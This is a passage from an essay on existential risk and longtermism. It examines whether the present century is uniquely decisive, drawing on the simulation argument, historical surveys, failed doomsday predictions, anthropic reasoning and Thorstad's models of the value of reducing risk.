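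The claim that we are powerless is a strong one, because with so many future lives at stake, even a minute effect on the risk would make someone very important. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. To escape the argument by claiming powerlessness, we would have to believe that our efforts achieve less than almost anyone who works on these dangers supposes. We would be basing that belief on a calculation about random sampling, without having examined any of those efforts.

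### The simulation argument

Bostrom also proposed, in 2003, that we may be living in a computer simulation. Riley Harris's *Summary: Simulation expectation* describes the reasoning. Future people might run millions of simulations of slightly different versions of the twenty-first century, whose inhabitants would have the same experiences as we do and think they were living in the real one. If simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people, we are probably simulated, though we can be only as confident of this as we are about how many there are of each.

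In his 2019 post, MacAskill adds that he expects our descendants to be drawn to simulating the most influential time in history, much as historians today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. If he is right, the more decisive our time looks, the more we should suspect that we live in a simulation. For example, if our descendants ran one simulation of each ordinary century and 99 of the decisive one, someone who seems to live in an ordinary century would have a 50% chance of living in a simulation, and someone who seems to live in the decisive century would have a 99% chance.

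If we are in a simulation, MacAskill thinks the case for working on extinction and AI is much weaker. A simulated world is more likely to have a short future, since whoever runs it can switch it off. Prolonging it may not add to the total amount of experience either, because if it ended, the simulators would run another one. And we would probably be missing some important fact about how to act. Our choices should depend on whether we live at the hinge of history *and* outside a simulation, and MacAskill concludes that seeming to live at the hinge should not greatly raise our confidence that both are true.

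Carl Shulman replied that the number of copies does not reduce what the originals can achieve. In his example, people at the real hinge influence 10^60 future people and have 10^50 simulated copies, while people at a less decisive time influence 10^55 and have 10^42 copies. The copies see what the originals see and tend to make the same choices. If we ask what everyone with our evidence should do, the answer depends almost entirely on the originals at the hinge, because they have by far the largest effect. Shulman allowed that this would change if most of the value in history lay inside simulations.

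The same numbers lead to a different conclusion if you count only what you yourself will bring about. At the hinge, you have about a 1 in 10^50 chance of being the original, so your expected influence is 10^60 divided by 10^50, or 10^10 people. At the less decisive time, it is 10^55 divided by 10^42, or 10^13 people. If the two cases are equally likely, it makes more sense to act as if you lived at the less decisive time, because your expected influence there is a thousand times greater. MacAskill similarly suggested in the discussion that the possibility of living at only the twentieth most influential time may deserve more attention than it first seems to, because fewer people would simulate it.

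Another commenter answered that this result comes from awkwardly pairing the self-sampling assumption with causal decision theory, which considers only what your own act will cause. If you add the self-indication assumption, the case with more copies becomes more probable by the same factor that makes you less likely to be the original, so the hinge again matters most. The hinge also matters most if you keep the self-sampling assumption but switch to evidential decision theory, on which you choose as if you were deciding for all your copies at once. MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, so the argument loses much of its practical force on his own view. Even on the least favourable pairing, with Shulman's numbers, acting on the small chance that you are an original at the hinge would help 10 billion people in expectation, more than anyone could expect to help within one simulated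 life.

### What we would have to know about the simulators

The argument also works only if simulators can create conscious people, want to, and prefer decisive periods. Nobody has evidence about what simulators would prefer. In the discussion of *Are we so good to simulate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that beings with finite resources would carry out only a few of the astronomically many possible projects that would take few resources. Another replied that a few simulations of us would be enough, since there is only one original. If the doomsday argument is right and humanity dies out soon, we will have no descendants to run simulations, so each argument weakens the other unless someone else runs the simulations.

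Philosophers also have not settled how the number of simulations bears on our chances of being in one. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than at the ground level of reality, and holds that it avoids some of the objections to Bostrom's argument. But Thomas rejects the common belief that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, must raise the odds that we are in one.

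MacAskill never put much weight on the simulation argument. He treated it as one way of spelling out the suspicion that something funny is going on when we seem to live at the most influential time. He said he preferred "more banal hypotheses", such as that some of the arguments for the hinge hypothesis are not very strong. His later paper gives two other arguments against the hinge hypothesis and does not include the simulation argument.

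He seems right to prefer the explanation that the arguments are mistaken. Informal arguments about the future often contain mistakes, whereas the simulation explanation requires guesses about the abilities and interests of beings we have never met. Mistaken arguments would also remove the premise of Mogensen's inference. If the evidence for a time of perils is weak, we have not learned that we are among the most important people who will ever live, so we don't have to choose between concluding that we are doomed and concluding that we are powerless.

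## Do people overrate the importance of their own time?

If the arguments for a decisive century are mistaken, one reason may be chronocentrism, the tendency to think one's own period more important than others. MacAskill suspects that two common biases contribute to it. One is salience. People can see what is happening around them, but they take past events for granted and cannot picture future events involving technologies and institutions that are still unknown. The other is confirmation bias, the habit of collecting arguments for what one already believes. MacAskill thinks he is at risk of bias too, because he would like the world to do much more to prevent extinction even if the danger is small. It would therefore suit him if other people thought the danger was large, and he may overstate it without noticing.

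Both suspicions are plausible, but whether people really do overrate their own time is a question for evidence.

### Diplomatic cables and the verdict of historians

To test people's judgement of the present, we need to compare how important events seemed at the time with how important they were judged to be later. *Predicting history* (2019), by Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, comes close to this comparison using 1,952,029 cables from the US State Department archives, sent by American diplomats and officials between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official documentary history of American foreign policy.

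The diplomats had not rated their cables for historical importance, so the researchers inferred it from how they had handled them. They picked out 22 pieces of information attached to the cables, such as the level of secrecy or a request for the president's attention, and gave each a positive or negative weight. The sum was the cable's score. They then set the cut-off that gave the best balance between false alarms and missed cables. For 1979, the results were:

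| | Historians chose it | Historians did not choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed important in 1979 | 17 | 753 |
| Did not seem important | 151 | 320,733 |

Historians passed over 97.8% of the 770 cables that had seemed important, or 44 for every one they chose. The false-positive rate was only 0.23%, meaning that few of the cables historians did not choose had seemed important. But there were so many routine cables that even this low rate produced far more false alarms than correct judgments.

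The same thing happens in MacAskill's argument from low priors. A 1979 cable picked at random had a 1 in 1,915 chance of entering the official history, while one that seemed important had a 1 in 45 chance. Seeming important therefore had a Bayes factor of about 43, far stronger than the factor of 3 he gives for a typical clinical trial, but a cable that seemed important still probably did not matter.

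The diplomats were better at judging the very largest events. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables in the collection were about events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia.

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an observer who knew everything about the present could not say what future historians would find significant, because that depends on what happens next. To imitate such an observer, the researchers trained a machine learning model on the text and handling of the cables from 1973 to 1978, together with the historians' choices, and tested it on 1979. Historians had chosen 27 of the 200 cables it picked, and it missed another 141 that they had chosen. One cable that it ranked near the bottom was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It looked like routine administration, but scholars now see it as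 an important moment in the history of gay rights.

These error rates probably overstate how often events were misjudged. Historians who need only one cable about a negotiation will leave out many others on the same subject. The researchers read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks. If those 83 count as correct, 55% of the model's picks were right instead of 13.5%. The researchers didn't do this check for the diplomats' score, but the same problem must affect it too.

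A secret, urgent cable shows only that an official wanted someone senior to read it that day, not that he expected historians to. Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The cables are weak evidence for that, because they let us compare events within a few years, not one century with another. They are better evidence that people struggle to recognise importance at all. Officials gave no sign of having noticed 151 of the 168 cables that mattered, so people living at a decisive time might also overlook what made it decisive.

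### What students call the most important events in history

Surveys of how people remember history cover much longer periods. For *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures* (2005), Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues asked people in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history. More than two thirds of the answers were events from the past hundred years. Between 2003 and 2006, Liu, Paez and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,600 university students in twelve other countries for *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009). They asked the students to imagine giving a seminar on world history and to list the seven most important events they would teach.

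On average, 72% of the events came from the twentieth or twenty-first century, and another 7% from the nineteenth. The share from after 1900 ranged from 62% in Russia to 96% in East Timor. World War II came first in ten of the twelve countries. None of the ten events that Indian students named most often dated from before 1900, although India is one of the world's oldest civilisations.

Someone who thinks the modern age is exceptional can reply that the students were right, because the twentieth century had two world wars, nuclear weapons and a Moon landing, and far more people lived through it than through any earlier century. But this does not explain how quickly the lists changed. In the first survey, with data from the 1990s, the French and Industrial Revolutions each appeared in the top ten of eight countries. In the second, the French Revolution appeared in three and the Industrial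 Revolution in six, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 appeared in nine and the Iraq War in eight. In East Timor, more students named the Iraq War than World War II. Some of the change may come from surveying different countries, but it is hard to believe that a war that had just begun had already proved more important than the French Revolution.

A survey by Pennebaker, Páez and Deschamps (2006) gives another reason to think that people overrate recent events. *Social representations of history, wars and politics* (Techio, Bobowik and colleagues, 2010) reports that when people named the ten most important events of the past thousand years, three were from the latest century. For the past hundred years, three were from the latest decade. For the past ten years, at least four were from the latest year. If important events were spread evenly, the most recent tenth of each period would supply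 one in ten. The twentieth century may have been unusually important, but people also favored the latest decade and the latest year, and these periods can hardly all have been exceptional.

The bias shrinks when people do not have to rely on memory. Techio and colleagues gave 1,179 students in Latin America, Europe and Africa a fixed list of events and asked them to rate each one's importance from 1 to 7. The students rated the Industrial Revolution (6.2) above World War II (5.9), and the French Revolution (5.6) above the Iraq War (5.1). But they still rated the Iraq War above the Russian Revolution (4.7) and the Thirty Years' War (4.2), which devastated Germany in the seventeenth century. Much of the bias therefore comes from what people can easily recall, and they can correct for it when reminded of the alternatives.

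Techio and colleagues suggest that each generation feels it is living in "the most important and innovative period of world history". This claim goes beyond the surveys, in which students ranked past events. To measure chronocentrism, researchers would have to ask people living at different times to compare their own century with earlier and later ones. The hinge hypothesis is mainly a comparison with future centuries, which surveys about past events cannot cover.

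### Two illusions about change

Psychologists have found other errors in how people place themselves in time. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less than those ten years older said they had changed. This error can also lead people to overpay. People would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert now by their favourite band of ten years ago.

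Adam Mastroianni and Gilbert reported a different error in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023). In surveys going back to 1949, and in at least 60 countries, people said that others had become less kind, honest and decent. Yet when researchers asked people about the present, for instance whether they had been treated with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert think that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, while their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, so the present looks worse than the past even if nothing has changed. As this explanation predicts, people perceive less decline, or none, when they judge those they know well or those who lived before they were born.

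The first pair of findings concerns people's own lives and the second concerns everyday morality, so neither is about living in a decisive era. Someone can believe that manners are declining and still think this century won't affect the distant future. But the studies do show that people can sincerely sense a turning point, in themselves or in society, where there is none. Mastroianni and Gilbert's result is the closer parallel, since people place the supposed decline within their own lifetimes.

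### Earlier claims to live at the decisive time

For more than two thousand years, people have claimed to live at a unique moment. In the third century BCE, Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in what is now China, urged him to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill gives this as an example of salience bias. But Qin did conquer its rivals, in 221 BCE, and although the dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, later rulers kept much of its system of central government for two thousand years. Li Si exaggerated, and had a motive to because he was trying to persuade the king, but he was right that the moment would shape China for a very long time.

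John Adams, the second American president, came close to the modern idea of lock-in when he wrote about his own time. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quotes him as writing that the institutions then being made in America would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that if they began wrongly, only an accident could put them right. MacAskill treats him as a possible exception to the rule that people living at formative times did not know it. The American constitution has lasted more than two centuries, which gives Adams's claim some support.

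In an 1815 letter to Thomas Jefferson, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Jefferson Adams and the American Future*, Adams also called the eighteenth century "the most honourable to human nature" of all past centuries. He was born in 1735 and had helped to shape the period he was praising.

The Millerites wrongly expected Christ to return in 1843 or 1844. William Miller, a Baptist preacher in the United States, had calculated the date from the Book of Daniel by taking its 2,300 days to mean years and counting them from 457 BCE. His followers settled on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. When nothing happened, some decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and they went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

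The novelist H. G. Wells changed his mind about what made his age decisive. In 1914, he described the First World War as the war that would end war. In *The Outline of History* (1920), he called human history a race between education and catastrophe. In his last book, *Mind at the End of Its Tether* (1945), he wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. Yet he also imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

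Winston Churchill's essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* (1924) is the closest of these to the modern argument. He wrote that humanity had, for the first time, the tools to exterminate itself, and that it had not become noticeably more virtuous or wiser. The claim about tools was false in 1924, because no weapon at the time could have killed everyone. But he also asked whether scientists might make a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town, and 21 years later a single bomb destroyed a city.

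Nuclear weapons gave such warnings a firmer basis, but the forecasts still weren't accurate. In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said that if countries kept building and spreading nuclear weapons, some were certain to go off within ten years. More countries built them, but nobody used one in war.

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known continuous record of this kind of worry. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by people who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has published it since 1947. The time left before midnight stands for how close humanity is to destroying itself. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first set it at seven minutes because that looked good on the cover. The *Bulletin* moved the hands to two minutes in 1953, after the first tests of hydrogen bombs, and back to seventeen in 1991, as the Cold War ended. In January 2026, it set them at 85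 seconds, the closest so far. Its reasons now include climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons.

The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because the crisis began and ended between two reviews. A minute on the Clock also does not correspond to any probability, so nobody can check whether a past setting was right. The Clock records how worried one group of experts was, but it does not measure risk and so cannot settle whether they worried too much.

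### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

The physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster made a claim that anyone can check. In 1960, he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. The decimal .87 of a year is 13 November.

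Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people, unlike animals competing for a fixed supply of food, can cooperate and invent, so a larger population is better at overcoming the limits on its own growth. On their curve, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Like Roodman's model of economic growth, the curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, and they joked that our descendants would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

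The forecast did well for a surprisingly long time:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years, the formula's population estimates were only slightly too low. For the start of 2026, it gave more than 200 billion people, while the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

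It failed because people began to have fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s, and they now have little more than two. Parents in most of the world chose smaller families as more children survived, girls stayed longer in school and contraception spread. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. The curve was based on the assumption that more people would mean faster growth, which was no longer true.

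Anyone who checked that assumption could have predicted the failure well before it showed up in the population totals. In 1990, the formula's total was still within about 6% of the real population, but the formula required growth of 2.7% that year, and the actual rate was under 2%.

This was not chronocentrism in the usual sense, because the same formula would not have made every generation expect the end in its own time. Someone who used it in 1500 would have put the critical date more than five centuries away. The prediction was right to treat its century as unusual, since population was growing faster than ever before. It was wrong to assume that the cause of past growth would continue to operate.

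### Why a crisis feels like the last one

The literary critic Frank Kermode offered a general explanation for such expectations in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967). He argued that people are born and die in the middle of history, unable to see its beginning or end, so they make sense of their lives by fitting them into a story that has both. This tempts people in each age to see their own crisis as pre-eminent, more worrying and more interesting than other people's. When a predicted date passes, believers usually keep the story and change the date. The Adventists also preserved their story, but they did so by keeping the date, 1844, and reinterpreting what had happened then.

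Kermode pointed out that people in the past who saw armies in the sky were as frightened as people who now think about nuclear bombs. This is a good reason not to judge a danger by how much people fear it, but the two dangers are not equal, because armies in the sky cannot kill anyone. Kermode was also interpreting literature and religion, and did not count how many people in each century felt this way. Many may have expected life to go on much as before.

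The belief is common today. In 2022, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% said yes while 58% said no (*About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is 'living in the end times'*). Among evangelical Protestants, 63% said yes, as did 76% of members of historically Black Protestant churches. This survey is closer to the hinge hypothesis than the surveys of past events are, because it is about the respondents' own time. But it covers one country at one date, and many respondents were presumably thinking of scripture, not weapons or AI.

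### Failed predictions that survivors can record

Anyone who looks back will find only failed predictions of human extinction, however dangerous the past was, because a correct one would have left nobody to record it. The failure of past predictions therefore does not show that present ones are wrong.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this kind of selection effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argued that disasters large enough to prevent observers from existing will be missing from the recent history of any observers who do exist. People who estimate the rate of such disasters by counting them will therefore guess too low.

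Critics accept that survivors always find a past without extinction, but deny that they should ignore their survival as evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 1% risk of extinction per century and half with a 50% risk. After ten centuries, people survive on about 450 of the safer planets and probably on one or none of the dangerous ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should be almost sure it is a safer one, because survivors on those planets outnumber the others by about 900 to 1. Jessica Taylor argued in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) that even the self-sampling assumption, which people often use to defend the anthropic shadow, leads to much the same result.

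John Leslie defended the doomsday argument, but one of his examples supports the critics. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He would not be alive to notice if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, humanity's survival can be evidence of safety even though nobody could observe its extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they estimated the natural risk of extinction.

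Failed predictions of extinction are evidence, but how strong they are depends on the claim we want to refute. Suppose that serious people have warned of extinction on twenty occasions. If such warnings were right half the time, humanity would have had a one in a million chance of surviving all twenty. If they were right 1% of the time, the chance would have been 82%. The record is therefore overwhelming evidence that such warnings are not usually right, but almost no evidence against a 1% chance that the next one is, which is a large risk for an event that would kill everyone.

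The selection effect also doesn't excuse failed forecasts of lesser disasters. If a few nuclear bombs had gone off in the 1960s, as Snow expected, billions of people would have survived to see that he was right. The effect could apply to the Millerites' forecast, since nobody would have been left to write history if it had come true. But if von Foerster had been right, people would have noticed that they were running out of room long before his predicted doomsday.

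The list of failures is a biased sample, because people remember and repeat dramatic claims, while those who thought their own time unremarkable had no reason to say so memorably. In his 2019 post, MacAskill adds that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology, citing the bicycle, the train, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and many modern drugs. He admits in a note that these are only anecdotes and says he would love to see someone investigate how often people overreact and underreact. Examples of underreaction are easy to find. Manufacturers sold asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer for decades before governments restricted them.

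### Biases against taking new dangers seriously

Other biases lead people to underrate their own time. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", relying on what experiments had achieved so far. Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

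Relying on precedent is usually sensible, but it fails for events that can happen only once or have only just become possible. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that many people do not buy flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it, and that they tend to protect themselves only against floods as bad as those they remember. Dams can make this worse by preventing the small floods that would have kept people careful. More people then build on the flood plain, and the rare flood that gets past the dam does more damage. People have no memory of a smaller version of human extinction that would prompt them to prepare for it.

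Psychologists use the term normalcy bias for a related tendency to assume that things will go on as usual, even after a disaster has begun. On 11 September 2001, some people in the World Trade Center shut down their computers and collected their belongings before starting down the stairs.

People also respond poorly to scale. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at stake, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have pictured a single suffering bird and based their answer on that image. If they treat human deaths the same way, a danger to eight billion people will not worry them much more than a danger to eight million.

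Yudkowsky thinks AI may well kill everyone, but he also describes errors that favour his own side. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one event within it. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than another group gave to a break for any reason. A vivid account of how AI takes over the world may persuade readers in the same way, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine even though it also makes it less likely to come true.

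Nobody has measured whether these errors, on balance, lead people to overrate or underrate how decisive this century is. The errors may also affect different people. Someone who spends years studying extinction is more prone to confirmation bias and to being swayed by detailed stories, while someone who has never thought about it is more likely to rely on precedent and be insensitive to scale. A gap in concern between specialists and the public therefore does not show whether specialists exaggerate or the public is complacent.

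### From a feeling to an argument

A rough calculation from the surveys suggests that feeling you live at a special time is only weak evidence that you do. Suppose that 39% of people believe they live in the end times at an ordinary time, as in Pew's survey, and that everyone would believe it at a decisive one. The belief would then be about 2.6 times (1/0.39) as probable at a decisive time. Someone who started with a 1 in 1,000 chance that her time was decisive should raise it to about 1 in 390 if she felt this way. Even 2.6 is generous, because it assumes that everyone would recognize a decisive time, and people easily miss what matters, as the officials who sent the cables did.

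Arguments need a different test, which is whether people in earlier centuries could have made them with equally good evidence. Miller's calculation fails badly, since a reader of Daniel in almost any century could have chosen another starting point and reached a date in his own lifetime. The argument from nuclear weapons passes because people in 1500, who may have felt just as threatened, could not have pointed to thousands of warheads. Karnofsky's calculation that growth cannot continue for 10,000 years passes too, because economies in 1500 were hardly growing.

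Passing the test shows only that a general tendency to overrate the present is not enough to explain why an argument seems convincing. It does not show that the argument is sound, since von Foerster's would have passed and he was wrong.

MacAskill relies on the danger of bias more than most participants in the debate, but says he does not like to use it to dismiss an argument outright. Bias should count most where people have had to fill gaps with judgement. A sense of drama could easily affect someone deciding whether the chance of losing control of AI is 1% or 10%, though it doesn't affect the number of warheads. A reader who suspects chronocentrism has good reason to lower estimates that depend on judgement, and to be especially careful with those from people who have built their careers on the danger. To refute the argument behind an estimate, the reader would still have to find the step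 that fails, as demographers could in von Foerster's case once birth rates began to fall.

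## Does high risk make reducing it more valuable?

People who think existential risk is high usually also think that hardly anything is worth more than reducing it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that the first belief often undermines the second. A large danger normally deserves more effort than a small one, but if every century is as dangerous as this one, people who get humanity safely through this century leave it facing just as much danger in the next.

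Thorstad sets the risk this century at 20%, close to the estimates by Ord and the Oxford conference. He doubts figures that high but accepts them here to see what follows. He also accepts that future lives count as much as present ones and that the best act is the one with the greatest expected value, so a longtermist cannot answer him by appealing to either principle.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

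He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he had already used in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Each century is worth the same amount, v, if humanity survives it. Each carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it, added up over all centuries:

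v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century plus the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. The expected gain is

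fr × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points and secures a future worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk raises it by only one point but secures a future worth fifty. Both are worth half a century.

The gain is also limited, since even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century. That is still an enormous good, but one donor can remove only a tiny part of the risk. If 10 billion people live in the century, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth about a hundredth of one life. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

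### Changing the assumptions

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so perhaps we should compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. This comparison weakens the pessimist's case further. If f is now an absolute reduction, the gain is fv/r. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 0.2%, because survivors can expect a future a hundred times longer at the lower risk.

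Later centuries might be worth more than this one, with more people living better lives. Thorstad lets the value of the nth century be n, n² or n³ times the present value. The cubic version could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. A 10% cut in this century's risk, say from 20% to 18%, is then worth the following number of present-day centuries:

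| Value of the nth century | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| n × v | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| n² × v | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| n³ × v | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth makes reducing risk more valuable for both the optimist and the pessimist, but far more so for the optimist, because most of the added value lies in centuries that the pessimist does not expect humanity to reach. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth will happen, because demographers expect the population to shrink and few societies would want to keep settling new worlds in all directions for thousands of years. He rejects endless exponential growth for much the same reason as Karnofsky.

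These patterns are all gradual, but a sudden jump in the value of a century would give a different result. A civilisation that captured all the Sun's light would have about two billion times as much as falls on the Earth. Suppose that every century after this one is worth a billion times as much as ours, while the risk stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 80 million present-day centuries. Even if the jump came only after ten centuries, the cut would be worth more than 10 million. Thorstad's result therefore holds only if the value of a century doesn't rise enormously while humanity still has a fair chance of being alive. Anyone who expects AI to set off explosive growth will doubt that premise.

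He also considers an action that reduces the risk in every century at once, which is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

Permanently cutting a 20% per-century risk to 18% is worth five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it to 2% raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 49, a gain of 45. That gain is large but hardly astronomical. Nobody has proposed an institution or invention that would lower the risk by nine-tenths for as long as humanity lasts.

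### The time of perils as a formula

The pessimist's best way out, Thorstad thinks, is to hold that the danger will pass. Let the risk be r in each of the next N centuries and a much lower rate, s, in every century after that. A future at the lower rate is worth v(1 − s)/s. As before, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. Humanity must then get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has a probability of (1 − r)^(N−1). The total gain is

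fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries and never exceeds v. The part after it is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be very large, but only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives the value, in present-day centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The last row applies Thorstad's formula to a lower risk than any he includes.

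| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001% | 16,000 | 8,192 | 2,684 | 288 |

(In the text of his draft, Thorstad gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. His formula and his own table give 16, and 160 belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

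To show why it matters that a perilous period is short, he imagines a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but who will have a long and happy life if she survives. She has a 64% chance of living to Monday, and it makes sense for her to spend heavily on improving that chance. If she faces the same daily risk for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the days she has.

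As intuition suggests, high risk makes reducing it more valuable, provided that the danger ends soon and humanity is safe afterwards. In the formula, the gain from reaching safety is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which rises with r until r equals 1/N and then falls. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, cutting the 20% risk by a tenth is worth only about a fifth as much as cutting the 2% risk by a tenth.

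Thorstad thinks pessimists have given too little reason to expect the risk to fall several hundredfold. They say the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Later technologies will be more powerful still, which suggests that the risk will rise. Pessimists therefore have to explain what will make people so much better at handling what they invent.

### Growing wiser

Sagan believed that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and that it would destroy itself if this continued. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity as it matures. A civilisation can have virtues that most of its members lack, much as a court can be fairer than the average juror.

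Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why such growth should be fast or how it would reduce the risk by so much. He gives the example of unity. A country with 5% of the world's people has little reason to pay for the safety of the other 95%. If all countries acted as one, decision-makers would care about the safety of at most twenty times as many people, but the pessimist needs the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Patience can also increase only so much. Governments can appoint commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

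The figure of twenty limits how much more a united world would care about the danger, but it doesn't limit how much safer that world would become. A modest increase in concern can be enough to change a decision, such as whether to ban a class of weapons, and a ban that works can remove most of a risk. Improvements can also multiply, so three separate tenfold reductions in risk make a thousandfold reduction. Thorstad allows that some combination of virtues might be enough, but nobody has worked out which ones, or why they should arrive within a few centuries.

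### Growing richer

Pollution often rises as a country industrialises, then falls as it grows rich. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from a ruined environment, so they spend more on protecting it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) extends this reasoning to existential risk.

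In Aschenbrenner's model, some people produce goods and others produce safety. The yearly risk rises with the output of goods and falls with the output of safety. As society grows richer, it is best to move more and more workers and researchers into safety. If the satisfaction people get from extra goods falls quickly enough, and goods do not raise the risk much more strongly than safety lowers it, the risk eventually shrinks towards zero and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years. Otherwise, he warns, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

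Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but raises three objections. Pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, and these dangers grow with knowledge, not with how much people consume. Safety research can also create new dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a system would be unwise. And even if the best policy would make humanity safe, governments may not follow it. Safety benefits every country no matter who pays for it, so each prefers to leave the cost to others.

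Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a new paper under the old title, replaced the model with one that they think meets the objection about consumption. The yearly risk is now

δ × A^α × x^β

where δ is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of this and give up the rest for safety, whether by paying for it or by banning profitable but dangerous products. Better technology now raises the risk directly. While people are poor, they give up nothing (x = 1) and the risk climbs. Once they are rich enough, they give up a growing share. Their consumption still rises, but the extra safety outweighs the danger that new technology adds, and the risk declines.

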